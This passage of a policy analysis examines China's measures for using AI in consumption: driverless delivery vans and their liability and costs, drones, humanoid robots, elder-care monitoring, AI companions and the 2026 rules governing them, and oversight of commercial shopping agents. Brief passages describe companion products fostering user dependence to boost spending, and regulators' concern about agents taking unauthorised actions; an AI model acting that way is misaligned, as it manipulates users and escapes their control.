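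Counts of cities open to driverless delivery vehicles also need careful reading. iResearch found that 103 cities had opened roads for trials by June 2025, and that Neolix had access to public roads in more than 70 cities and regions. In early 2026, Neolix itself claimed permits in over 300. Some of the difference may be growth, but the count could also treat a permit for one industrial park the same as a permit for a whole city.

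An insider cited by 何 says officials in some places may soon manage vans much as they manage shared bicycles. Several brands would join one system, and the city would set each brand's quota based on its safety, activity and reliability. This would give operators a reason to remove idle vans from the street.

### Crashes and liability

A delivery van's legal category can affect both who is held responsible for a crash and whether the van can be insured. In October 2021, a van belonging to delivery company Meituan was crossing a junction in Beijing's Shunyi district when a private car turned towards it. According to Meituan's account in IT之家, the van braked and stopped in the road, and the car hit it. The police held Meituan fully responsible because they treated the van as a motor vehicle and it was outside the motor lane. Yet Meituan had been unable to buy compulsory motor insurance because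 the van did not count as a motor vehicle for that purpose.

Beijing's later rules put such vans in the non-motor lane, which would probably have weakened the case against Meituan. The rules don't settle who pays when a van is at fault. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, the owner or manager of a fully automated vehicle that is at fault compensates the victim, and can then claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. This means an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove a software fault.

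However, a van's owner and manager can be different companies. In Shenzhen's Longgang district, Neolix supplies the technology, a leasing firm owns the vans, a freight platform provides the orders and another company handles operations and supervision. Their contracts should state who insures each van, who keeps the driving records and who takes calls after a crash.

Criminal liability is less settled. In the Chinese legal paper *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, 皮勇 argues that existing offences are hard to apply to the maker or user of a car that was driving itself. 皮勇 proposes that makers have safety duties for as long as a vehicle is in use, and that they be prosecuted in serious cases if they refuse to fulfil them.

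Public accident records are too limited to show whether the vans are safer than human drivers. In Shaanxi province, a Zelos van dragged an electric scooter that had reportedly been lying in the road after an earlier accident (the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1438* gives the location as Xianyang). A day later, another Zelos van hit a parked SUV while under manual control, according to Carscoops, and the company promised software updates. A fair safety record would include the second crash too, since running a driverless fleet includes moving vans manually.

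iResearch repeats a claim that the rate of system errors in Neolix vans can be 90% below the accident rate of human drivers. But a system error and an accident are different events, so the percentage means little. Neolix reported around 200 million km of automated driving by July 2026, enough to calculate a useful crash rate, but the company's announcement (2026) gives no number of crashes. A city could make that number, with injuries and road type, a condition of renewing a permit.

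### Fleets, prices and idle vans

iResearch estimates that operators put about 22,000 driverless vans into service in China in 2025, bringing the total to around 30,000. Neolix accounted for 51.6% of that year's vans, and the company with the next-largest share for 32.3%. By early 2026, Neolix, Zelos and White Rhino (白犀牛), which works closely with the courier SF Express, held 95% of the market, according to an industry association that 何 cites.

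Neolix's worldwide fleet grew from over 16,000 vans in early 2026 to over 25,000 in July. Zelos has since merged with the driverless van business of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, and claims to have the largest fleet of its kind. Fleet size doesn't measure how much the vans are used. Neolix's vans drove roughly 100 million km in the five months or so between its two announcements, or about 33 km per van a day.

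Van prices depend on what is included. Neolix's X6 costs about 125,000 yuan at a discount. Zelos sold its E6 for as little as 19,800 yuan and charged separately for the software, but has stopped selling that model. One insider told 何 that more expensive chips, memory and batteries had added more than 10,000 yuan to the cost of a van. Buyers have also complained about repairs.

Van makers are now looking for customers beyond parcel delivery. An industry source told the news agency 财联社 (2026) in June that courier firms had fallen to 40% of customers or less because their thin margins keep van prices down. Supermarkets, pharmacies and wholesalers may pay more, but makers have to redesign the vans to carry heavy drinks and keep vaccines cold.

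Some companies are moving up to driverless light trucks. Zelos's Z20 carries 4.2 tonnes, and its tail lift can load pallets without a dock. In the National Business Daily report *无人轻卡风口起* (段思瑶, 2026), an executive at an unnamed company said such trucks could cut the cost per kilometre by 40% to 50%, and that the best early use was between 2 and 4 a.m., when drivers are scarce. Xue Yapeng, a vice-president of Zelos, said scale would bring large savings at 50,000 trucks, but described this figure as an industry consensus, not an exact calculation.

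Qingdao is the clearest example of driverless vans being deployed ahead of demand. Neolix runs more than 1,200 there. Since 2025, customers have been able to book one through Didi's freight service, with fares from 9.9 yuan. iResearch reports that in a March 2026 sample, the average order cost 30.90 yuan by driverless van and 93.18 yuan by an ordinary small van. Some of the saving for shopkeepers comes from subsidies and promotional prices.

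An insider in 何's report estimates that each Qingdao van gets four or five orders a day, which leaves 70 to 80 yuan towards its costs. Owning the van costs almost 100 yuan a day, so the operator loses 20 to 30 yuan before paying for charging, insurance, repairs or supervision. At about 17 yuan per order, a van needs six orders a day to cover ownership alone. Neolix (2026) reported a peak of more than 6,500 orders a day in the city, or only about 5.4 for each of 1,200 vans.

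Investors can cover such losses for a while. Neolix raised nearly $400 million in October 2026, partly to expand its operating network, according to TechNode's *Autonomous delivery vehicle maker Neolix raises nearly $400 million* (2026). A growing fleet is therefore weak evidence that the vans earn back their costs.

### How many parcels a van needs

For a regular parcel route, iResearch puts the monthly cost of an electric van and its driver at 8,233 yuan and that of a driverless van at 2,583 yuan, 69% less. But the driverless figure includes only depreciation and power, not insurance, repairs or supervision.

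A more complete estimate of the driverless van's daily cost is 147 yuan. This includes the insider's figure of 100 yuan for ownership and, based on iResearch's figures, 17 yuan for power and 10 yuan for insurance and repairs, if these cost the same as for the driven van. The other 20 yuan is for a supervisor, assuming one person watches ten vans and earns the driver's wage of 6,000 yuan a month.

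The van with a driver costs 274 yuan a day, or 0.137 yuan per parcel if it carries 2,000 parcels, about the most that iResearch reports for Neolix's X6. If a depot pays an outside haulier that rate, it saves 0.137 yuan on every parcel it moves to its own driverless van. The driverless van costs 147 yuan a day, so it breaks even at about 1,070 parcels a day (147 ÷ 0.137).

| Vans per supervisor | Cost per van per day | Parcels to break even | Result at 2,000 parcels | Result at 1,000 | Result at 400 |
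|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 147 yuan | 1,070 | +128 yuan | −9 yuan | −92 yuan |
| 3 | 193 yuan | 1,410 | +81 yuan | −56 yuan | −138 yuan |
| 1 | 327 yuan | 2,380 | −52 yuan | −189 yuan | −272 yuan |

With one supervisor per van, the depot loses money even on a full day. Higher pay matters less. If the supervisor of ten vans earned twice as much, the break-even point would rise to about 1,215 parcels. If the depot now has to pay someone 25 yuan for an hour of unloading that the haulier's driver used to do, the break-even point rises by about another 180 parcels.

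The result also depends on what the van replaces. A depot that would otherwise employ a full-time driver saves most of that wage, whether the van carries 400 parcels or 2,000, while a depot whose courier already drives to the village for other reasons saves almost nothing. Officials should therefore ask how each depot delivered parcels before it used the van.

The vans may reduce the total cost of delivery by less than some claims suggest. The courier company YTO Express spent 1.27 yuan per parcel on final delivery in 2024, about 61% of its total cost per parcel. On the figures above, the trip between depot and station accounts for only about a tenth of that 1.27 yuan. Much of the remaining work is handing parcels to customers, which these vans don't do. There may be a separate saving if couriers who no longer have to fetch parcels from the depot can deliver more of them.

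Rural routes are the hardest to run profitably. iResearch notes that stops are farther apart and roads are worse, but vans could help where drivers are scarce. Neolix opened a regular parcel route in Tibet in August 2025. This shows that a van can work in harsh conditions, but the company did not report how many parcels it carries. At 400 parcels a day, the van in the example would need to earn another 92 yuan, perhaps by bringing farm produce back to town.

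### Delivery by drone

A drone can cross a river or valley that a van would take an hour to drive round. A worker attaches the parcel and checks the battery. Software plans a route that avoids buildings and restricted airspace, and should cancel the flight if the wind is too strong. The drone uses satellite positioning and sensors to stay on course, while a person monitors it and can order it to return. At the destination, the drone lands at a station or lowers the parcel on a cable. AI helps most with recognising obstacles and finding a clear place to land.

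Permission for drone deliveries comes mainly from the aviation authorities. Under national rules in force since 2024, most commercial operators need a certificate from the civil aviation authority, and flights in controlled airspace, which includes everything above 120 metres, need clearance. Commercial operators must also carry liability insurance, so they should not face the insurance gap that Meituan found in 2021.

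In its 2025 opinions on postal technology, the State Post Bureau supports developing drones for feeder routes and final delivery, but iResearch's summary limits low-altitude services to places where they suit local conditions. That limit makes sense because a van can carry hundreds of parcels per trip, whereas a small drone carries one or a few and needs a fresh battery after a short flight. The break-even method is the same, but the saving per parcel has to be much larger. Drone delivery might be justified for urgent medicine going to an island clinic, but probably not for running shoes going to a city flat.

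### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots may take over some warehouse jobs. China produced more than 40,000 of them in the first half of 2026, and the industry ministry forecasts more than 100,000 for the full year. Wei Wei, the ministry official, said companies were speeding up "validation and deployment" in more than 300 types of setting, including warehouses, restaurants, shops and homes, according to 黃. During validation, engineers may stand beside the robot and its maker may cover the cost, whereas deployment ought to mean that a customer pays for work that someone would otherwise have to do.

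The sales figures don't separate them either. According to 聯合新聞網's *智元上半年營收近百億 拿下全球人形機器人43%市占*, the manufacturer AgiBot (智元) delivered 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year and claimed 43% of the world market. If that share refers to units, the world market was about 22,600 robots, far fewer than the 40,000 that China alone produced. AgiBot and the ministry may define a humanoid differently, or makers may have built many robots they hadn't yet delivered.

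AgiBot has proposed a better measure than the number of robots delivered. Its measure, Worken, multiplies the number of active robots by the hours each works on its own and by the ratio of actual to expected output. If a warehouse owns 100 robots but uses only 20, for five hours each at half the expected output, the result is 50 useful hours. A count of robots delivered would still be 100. Worken depends on an accurate output ratio, so an outside body should define the task and check the results.

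Neither Wei's remarks nor AgiBot's figures include a success rate for warehouse work. To interpret such a rate, readers would also need to know the robot's speed and how often staff have to step in. At 200 picks an hour, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails twice an hour, and one that succeeds 95% of the time fails ten times. If each failure takes a worker three minutes to fix, the second robot takes up half of that worker's time.

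Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. Anta's shuttles move thousands of boxes an hour, so a humanoid makes more sense for awkward jobs in buildings designed for people. An official can distinguish a trial from regular work by asking for three months of shift records and the customer's invoices, then checking whether the customer kept the robot after any subsidy ended.

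## Using AI in care, health, catering and tourism

Measures 4, 5 and 6 apply AI to services, where machines have to work around people. Lin Jian, deputy director of a trade research institute under the Ministry of Commerce, explained the reasoning in June, when the "AI plus consumption" opinions came out. Lin expected AI to overcome the limits that high labour costs and low standardisation place on service spending, according to AsiaOne's *China announces measures to promote AI integration with consumption*.

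Labour costs matter because much service work is hard to speed up. A carer who helps four people wash in a morning can't help eight without rushing them, so the price of care tends to rise with wages. Buying services is also risky because they aren't very standardised. A family can compare two rice cookers by their specifications, but it learns how well a cleaner works only after paying. AI can lower costs if it takes over part of the work, and it can lower the risk if a platform keeps reliable records. But a care home that buys sensors and keeps all its night staff will spend more, even if its residents are safer.

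Online sales rose 25.7% for travel, 13.9% for everyday services and 12.2% for catering in the first nine months of 2026, Economic Daily reported. These figures don't measure the effect of AI. Online sales can rise without any extra spending, for example when a family books its usual cleaner through an app instead of by phone.

### Household services

Suppose a customer asks a household service platform for a three-hour clean of a flat with a cat. The software turns the message into a job description, rules out cleaners who are busy or allergic to cats, and proposes one of the rest. The cleaner checks in by phone on arrival, ticks off each task as it is done and photographs the result. The software replaces an agency's phone calls and paper files. Meng Yue of the Ministry of Commerce described online records like these as a main benefit of smart platforms.

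Some of the benefit doesn't need AI. The State Council's opinions on service consumption, *国务院关于促进服务消费高质量发展的意见*, had already called for a better credit-check service for household workers and an electronic certificate for home visits. Customers can use these to check who is at the door, and they require little more than an accurate database.

Records can also mislead, because they may show that a cleaner spent three hours in a flat but not whether the oven is clean. An automatic scoring system may mark down a cleaner whose phone lost its signal in the lift, so workers need to be able to appeal to a person. A city could check whether a platform improves quality by comparing complaints per 1,000 visits before and after the platform is introduced.

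Robots that do housework are further from ordinary use. A photograph in Global Times' *China unveils action plan to boost smart home consumption with age-friendly products* shows a humanoid robot folding bed linen at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. A household would also need to know how long the robot takes and what it does when there are toys on the bed.

### Monitoring and alarms in elderly care

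An emergency system for older people uses sensors and software to detect signs of trouble, such as a fall, and alerts someone who can help. Shanghai's plan for care technology, *上海市推进养老科技创新发展行动方案（2024—2027年）*, covers the main types of sensor. Wearable devices measure temperature, blood oxygen and the heart's electrical activity, while infrared sensors and millimetre-wave radar follow movement indoors. Radar analyses reflected radio waves, so it can detect a sudden drop to the floor without filming anyone, which makes it more suitable than a camera for a bathroom. A wristband gives more information about the body but can't monitor the wearer while it is on its charger.

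These systems can replace some routine night checks and the daily phone call from a worried relative, but people who fall still need someone there to help them get up.

Every fall detector misses some falls and raises some false alarms, and reducing one type of error usually increases the other. In a hypothetical care home, 100 residents have 150 falls a year. On its sensitive setting, the detector detects 90% of falls but raises one false alarm per resident every ten days. On its cautious setting, it detects 80% and raises half as many false alarms. Staff spend five minutes on each false alarm.

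| Setting | Falls caught | Falls missed | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 135 | 15 | 3,650 | 1 in 28 | 304 hours |
| Cautious | 120 | 30 | 1,825 | 1 in 16 | 152 hours |

Even on the cautious setting, most alarms are false, and staff may start to respond more slowly. The system can reduce false alarms by asking through a speaker whether the resident is all right, but it should treat silence as an emergency. A resident with dementia may answer "yes" while lying on the floor with a broken hip. Flat batteries and network failures can also cause the system to miss falls. A care home should therefore test the whole process regularly, including how long staff take to arrive, and keep its night rounds until it knows how many falls the system misses.

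Response times in Xiqing, a district of Tianjin, fell from 30 minutes to 10 after it set up a digital care centre, according to an official list of model cases, *2025年老年友好型社会建设典型案例*. The centre connects a district platform with local staff and outside services, and the district combined monitoring with electronic health records and safer home fittings. The applicant supplied the response-time figure, and the case summary does not give the number of calls, compare Xiqing with another district, or specify whether "response" means answering a call or reaching the person's home. Because the district reorganised its services at the same time, some of the gain may have come from better staffing rather than AI.

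The industry and civil affairs ministries set out a national pilot of care robots for 2025 to 2027 in their notice *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知*. Each trial must last at least six months. Developers of robots for private homes must install at least 200 units in at least 200 households. For shared settings, the minimum is 20 units across 20 communities or 20 care homes. The robots may help with disability or dementia care, companionship, health, daily tasks or the home environment.

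These minimums are large enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If the 200 households had 30 falls during a trial and the detector caught 27, its measured success rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 97%. A developer could meet the minimum for shared settings with one robot per care home, which would reveal little about whether a home can manage with fewer staff.

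### Older people who can't use the system

An older person may speak a dialect that the software doesn't recognise, be unable to read the screen, or forget to charge the device. 冯润桓 and 徐同灿 (2026), two Tsinghua University researchers, argue in *银发无界* that basic safety and necessary care should not depend on income, location or digital skills. The company 小橙集团 funded their report, though the researchers state that they did the analysis independently.

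Price is another barrier. A care centre in Beijing's Xicheng district has four exoskeletons, powered frames that help people walk. According to IT之家, a portable model costs 18,000 to 28,000 yuan, and people can use the medical model at the centre or rent it. Rental suits someone who needs the device for three months after an operation.

Several newer policies address these barriers. A smart-home plan from September promotes simpler controls and dialect recognition, and lets local governments set subsidies. In November, a National Development and Reform Commission official said that education for older people should teach them to use new technology, IT之家 reported. The Ministry of Civil Affairs, which did not sign the October guidelines, has joined five other bodies in promoting care robots and other products for older people. Later in November, four departments issued a plan for elderly care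 and childcare that includes upgrading 2,000 ageing public care homes. The plan also encourages trials of AI agents, robots and wearables.

Training won't help everyone. Someone with advancing dementia may lose the ability to use a system they managed well a year earlier, so an emergency service still needs a simple button, a phone line and in-person visits. Officials should also record how many people stop using a device, and why, because installation counts include devices that people no longer use.

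### Health management and pharmacy

Measure 4 includes health management among its medical uses. Software can follow a patient's blood pressure readings and alert a clinic when they keep rising. A pharmacy system can check a new prescription against the patient's allergies and other medicines and warn the pharmacist of a possible conflict. In rehabilitation, a camera can track how far a patient bends a knee and count the repetitions. These tools replace some routine calls, manual checks and supervised sessions.

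Chinese rules reserve the main medical decisions for licensed staff. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules on online diagnosis and treatment (互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）) bar AI software from replacing a doctor in a consultation. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription, and the rules forbid AI from generating prescriptions automatically. A pharmacist must review a prescription before the pharmacy dispenses the medicine. A clinic can therefore use AI to collect symptoms, organise records and warn of mistakes, but a doctor must make the diagnosis.

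*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested a tool that fits this division of work, comparing 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned of possible errors. In a sample of records reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but their patients did not report significantly better results. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

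The result supports using AI to give clinicians a second check, especially where specialists are scarce, but not an app that advises patients on its own. Such an app might reassure someone whose chest pain needs urgent treatment, and no clinician would be there to notice the mistake. A Chinese county would need its own trial, because its patients, records and clinical guidelines differ from Nairobi's.

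### Automated kitchens and ordering

Restaurants can use AI for ordering, cooking and delivery. Earlier official measures on new forms of consumption (*关于打造消费新场景培育消费新增长点的措施*) encourage food recommendations based on past orders, preferences and dietary restrictions. These recommendations can save customers time, but they depend on accurate ingredient lists. If a cook switches to a sauce that contains peanuts and nobody updates the list, the system may recommend the dish to someone with a peanut allergy.

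In an automated kitchen, a machine adds measured ingredients to a heated drum, turns them and stops at a set time. It replaces much of the hand stirring and makes the dish more consistent, but staff still wash vegetables, load ingredients and clean the machine. A fixed recipe is enough for many dishes, so an automated kitchen doesn't necessarily use AI. AI is more useful for forecasting how many portions people will want, which can reduce waste.

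The June opinions on AI and consumption promote smart canteens in offices, schools and hospitals, CGTN reported. Canteens suit automation because they cook large quantities of a few dishes, but the savings may be small. Suppose a machine costs 120,000 yuan and works 300 days a year for five years. It then costs 80 yuan per working day, before power and repairs. If it saves three hours of work a day at 25 yuan an hour, it saves 75 yuan and loses money. If it saves four hours, it saves 100 yuan, which leaves 20 yuan a day for power and repairs. The case studies that officials are to publish under measure 4 would be more useful if they included hours of work, food waste and repair costs.

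### Culture, tourism, education and sport

The culture ministry's 14 pilots on AI in culture and tourism cover areas such as museums, theatres, snow tourism and visitors from abroad, according to Italpress' *Cina intende ampliare l'uso dell'IA nel settore turistico*. The ministry published the list the week before the October press conference. It wants to find uses of AI that other places can copy.

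Chuanshan Academy in Hengyang, Hunan province, introduced a virtual version of the philosopher Wang Fuzhi in 2025. Visitors can talk to it and see notes on Wang's works through augmented reality glasses, which lay digital images over the real view. This replaces part of a static display. Visits rose 110.84% that year, and study groups made up 59.26% of visitors, according to People's Daily Online's *AI drives high-quality development of cultural tourism across China*.

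The increase may owe more to school trips than to the technology. For every 100 visitors in 2024, the academy had about 211 in 2025. Of these, 125 came in study groups and 86 did not. The number of visitors outside study groups therefore fell, unless study groups already made up more than 14% of visitors in 2024. The virtual philosopher may have attracted the schools, but to find out, the academy would need to ask them or compare itself with similar museums that did not introduce one.

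Trip planners replace some of the searching that travellers do across several apps. People's Daily Online reported that a planner in Dalian had served nearly 430,000 users, but that figure doesn't show how many of them visited or spent more. In Hangzhou, an AI guide gives tourists current visitor numbers for sights around West Lake. The curator of a little-known craft pavilion there said that several people had found it through the guide. That benefit is plausible, and the pavilion could measure it by asking visitors how they heard of the place.

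AI guides can also reduce language barriers. One company's system, which supports more than ten major languages and over 70 others, was in use at more than 100 museums and scenic sites by March 2026, according to Global Times' *AI-powered 'tour guides' reshape China's tourism sector, boost consumption*. The company builds a separate knowledge base for each venue so that staff can trace an answer's source. Museums need to check the answers in each language because translation can introduce errors, such as a wrong date in the Spanish version of a correct Chinese explanation. AI trip planners also need current opening hours, and can cause crowding if they send everyone to the same quiet site.

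Measure 5 also covers education and sport. 祝 reported that officials plan to open more courses on the national education platform to the public, including working people, and to promote interactive ways to watch sport. The simpler televisions it covers, which need no separate box, may help older viewers more than any new AI function.

### How companion products work and sell

Measure 6 promotes companion robots and virtual humans, which are computer-generated characters with a face, a voice or both. Most combine a language model with a fixed personality and a memory. If a user tells a companion that she misses her daughter, the software looks up what it has stored about the daughter, perhaps her name and her move to Shenzhen. The model uses these details to write a reply in character, and other software speaks it aloud. A robot may also have touch sensors and lean towards someone who strokes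 it. Afterwards, the system saves a note for the next conversation, which it may start itself.

An AI companion's memory saves users from having to explain their lives again each day, but it can also make them reluctant to stop using it. A lawyers' guide on Mondaq, *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, notes that companies may use this attachment to encourage longer use and more spending. A lonely user might be better off seeing friends more often, but the company would then earn less.

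Sales of companion robots on Alibaba's platforms rose nearly fivefold in the second half of October from a year earlier, but the company did not disclose the number sold, according to The Straits Times. Sales of AI toys passed 100 million yuan within a year of becoming a separate category. That would be about a million toys at 99 yuan each, or fewer if the average price was higher. The category also includes products such as a learning camera that identifies leaves and insects, so its sales don't measure demand for companionship.

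### Evidence on loneliness and dependence

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, a companion kept reducing loneliness over a week, but a week is too short to show whether people later see less of their friends.

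A four-week experiment with 981 people gives more reason for caution. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI randomly assigned participants to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less with other people. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The experiment also can't show how participants would have felt without a chatbot, because everyone had one.

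Neither study tested companion robots with older people in China. A care home could test them by giving robots to a random half of the residents who want one and offering them to the rest six months later. Staff would need to record visits and conversations with other residents as well as loneliness, since a robot could cheer up a resident even as her neighbours visit less often.

张颖 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, cites a review of 71 news articles that described 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots, including suicides and psychiatric hospital admissions. News coverage favours extreme cases and doesn't prove that a chatbot caused each crisis. The review therefore can't establish how common such harm is, but it does show why providers need to plan for users in danger.

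### The rules now in force

China now has binding rules on this kind of product. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）*, on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. It and four other bodies issued the final Interim Measures for human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Xinhua.

Descriptions based on the draft are partly out of date. The draft covered AI that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users, but the final rules apply only if the emotional interaction is continuing. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools that don't involve such interaction. The final rules also omit the draft's requirement that a human take over when a user clearly threatens suicide, and its ban on services that imitate an older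 user's relatives.

The main duties below follow the full text in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation.

| Users | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| All minors | Offer no virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships; identify minors and switch them to a minors' mode or take other prescribed steps; provide time limits and reminders of reality |
| Children under 14 | Get a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like service and for processing their personal data |
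| Parents and guardians | Let them receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending |
| Older people | Give guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to questions and requests for help |
| People in severe distress | Produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help |
| People in clear danger of suicide, self-harm or serious financial loss | Step in with help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact |
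| Everyone | Make clear that they are talking to AI; remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use; let them leave easily |

The two-hour reminder applies to all users, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards people who show signs of dependence. For those people, the rules require an additional, prominent notice that the replies come from AI. The provision on financial loss is relevant to fraud. If an older user says she is about to transfer her savings to a caller claiming to be a police officer, the provider has to intervene and contact her family or another emergency contact.

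Providers must assess safety before launch, when new technology significantly changes the service, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They send the assessment report to the provincial cyberspace office. If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn a provider and suspend new registrations. In serious cases, regulators can also close the service and fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered. A large company could easily pay that, so closure is the greater threat.

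The rules had an effect before they came into force. Several leading apps announced that they would close their agent services on 15 July, and some moved them to separate apps, according to the Mondaq guide. This may have made supervision easier, but closing a companion can upset a user who depends on it. Providers must now give notice before ending a service, or promptly publish an announcement if they can't.

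### Gaps in coverage and enforcement

General chatbots are the largest gap in the rules. 张颖 points out that people can become emotionally dependent on them too, even though question-answering and work tools are usually not covered. In the Mondaq guide's view, a "work assistant" may be covered if it remembers an employee's moods and maintains an emotional relationship. Regulators therefore need to look at how a product behaves over several weeks, not just its name.

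The ban on encouraging dependence is also hard to apply. When an AI companion asks "How did your hospital visit go?", the question may offer useful support or give the user a reason to stay online. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Xinhua that regulators still need more detailed supervision and supporting standards.

Age is an imperfect guide to who needs protection. Two legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), criticised the draft for defining vulnerable groups too narrowly and proposed taking mental state into account. The final rules protect adults in a crisis, but before one, a depressed 35-year-old gets fewer safeguards than a healthy teenager. The scholars also wanted separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This matters when one company makes a robot's body, another supplies its model and a care home gives the robot to residents.

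App stores must check that companion apps have completed their assessments and filings. A robot that works without an app doesn't go through that check, so shops and care homes should ask its maker for the safety assessment. The Cyberspace Administration has also published draft rules on virtual humans, as 汉坤 (2026) noted in an April legal commentary. Companies that use such characters will need to follow the final version.

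Inspectors can test some of the duties with trial accounts. They could pose as a 12-year-old who wants a virtual girlfriend and record whether the service refuses, or as a pensioner about to send money to a stranger and record whether it contacts the pensioner's emergency contact. They could also ask to stop talking and record whether the service ends the conversation without pleading with the user to stay.

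## Rules for commercial agents, data and trials

China has had binding rules specifically for companion services since July 2026, but it has none for commercial agents, even though an agent that spends money can harm a shopper within seconds. The guidelines address this in measure 15 and in the part of measure 14 on data.

### What the nine bodies promise

The last column reflects public announcements up to early December, less than seven weeks after publication.

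| Promise | Strength of the wording | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Graded governance of commercial agents | Proceed "prudently and steadily" | An outline for agents in general; no grades for commerce |
| Limits on collecting, using and sharing business data | Clarify them | General data laws; nothing specific to commerce |
| A negative list of data uses | Explore publishing one | No published list |
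| Monitoring and warnings of data risks | Set up a system | No system announced for commerce |
| Stress tests and sandbox trials | Allow them within controllable limits | Sandboxes in finance; none announced under the guidelines |
| Trusted data spaces and shared data sets (measure 14) | Build "a batch" | National pilots that began before the guidelines |

Under graded governance, agents that can do more damage face stricter rules. An agent that only recommends washing machines might need a self-check, while one that buys prescription medicine might need testing before launch. These examples are hypothetical, because the nine bodies set no grades and name only one criterion, the setting in which the agent works. The L1 to L4 grades for devices don't serve this purpose because they rate ability, not risk.

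Some of China's free trade zones already use negative lists, which identify data that a company needs clearance to send abroad. Data not on the list can leave without it. A list under measure 15 would instead cover uses of data, such as setting a price according to the shopper's phone model. A small shop could follow such a list easily, but a company might read it as permission for everything else. The drafters would need to make clear that the general data laws still apply.

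### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents throughout the economy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). These guidelines outlined a grading system. All three bodies later signed the October guidelines. Regulators want to restrain agents and also spread their use. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gave privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as reasons for acting. The official also cited the government's aim of more than 70% adoption of smart devices, agents and similar products by 2027.

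According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the framework separates decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. For example, a shopping agent might search and compare products alone, pay up to an authorised limit, and leave any change to that limit to the user. Users keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over its actions.

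In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may work, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, they are to rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry codes. Shopping is not among the examples for either category. A regulator could reasonably treat product advice as lower-risk and payment as sensitive. Until regulators decide, retailers can prepare by keeping test results, a record of model versions and a log of each purchase, which the stricter rules would probably require.

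The May document is a set of opinions, so it carries no fines. It supports compulsory standards for a list of fields that includes health care, transport, media and public security, but not commerce. On 22 May regulators also approved eight technical documents on connecting agents to each other, which Han Kun (汉坤) lists as guidance. A binding law may follow, since the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

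Regulators can still act under existing rules. Shanghai's cyberspace office had more than 14,000 offending agents removed in the first stage of a campaign, according to 世界新聞網's *賭博預測、一鍵脫衣惹議 豆包、千問15日下架AI智能體*. The main targets included agents that "undressed" people in photographs or promoted gambling. Such content is easy to recognise, but an inspector would have to run many test purchases to catch an agent that favours its maker's partners.

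### Duties that already bind a firm

| Source of the duty | What a firm has to do | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | Have a legal basis, such as consent; collect only necessary data; get separate consent for sensitive data, such as financial accounts | Cyberspace and sector regulators | Up to 1 million yuan for refusing to correct a breach; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases |
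| E-Commerce Law | Offer results that don't depend on the shopper's profile; mark paid rankings as advertising | Market regulators | Up to 500,000 yuan for failing to offer the untargeted results |
| Consumer protection law | Describe goods accurately; accept most online returns within seven days | Market regulators and courts | Fines of up to ten times the illegal gain, or 500,000 yuan if there was none; for fraud, a refund plus three times the price |
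| Labelling measures for AI-made content | Add a visible label and a hidden marker in the file | Cyberspace, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | No separate fine; penalties come from other laws |
| Ban on hidden price discrimination | Charge the same price for the same item on equivalent terms unless the shopper knows of the difference | Market and cyberspace regulators | Fines under the personal information law if the firm used personal data to set unfair prices |
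| May 2026 agent guidelines | Keep the agent within its authorisation and leave the final say to the user | Cyberspace and sector regulators | None of their own |

The data law matters most for agents that read a phone's screen. The phone's owner can consent to the agent seeing a delivery address, but can't consent for a friend whose message pops up while the agent is searching. A developer can reduce this problem by hiding notifications from the agent and deleting screenshots after each task.

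Rules in force since February 2026 forbid platforms from covertly charging shoppers different prices on equivalent terms, according to Marketing-Interactive's *China unveils guidelines targeting AI livestreaming and unfair eCommerce practices*. An inspector could test for this by opening the same listing from two accounts at the same minute with the same delivery address. An advertised discount for new customers would explain a difference, but a higher price for a shopper who rarely compares shops would be suspicious. The rules also give anyone whose complaint was handled only by AI the right to request a human review.

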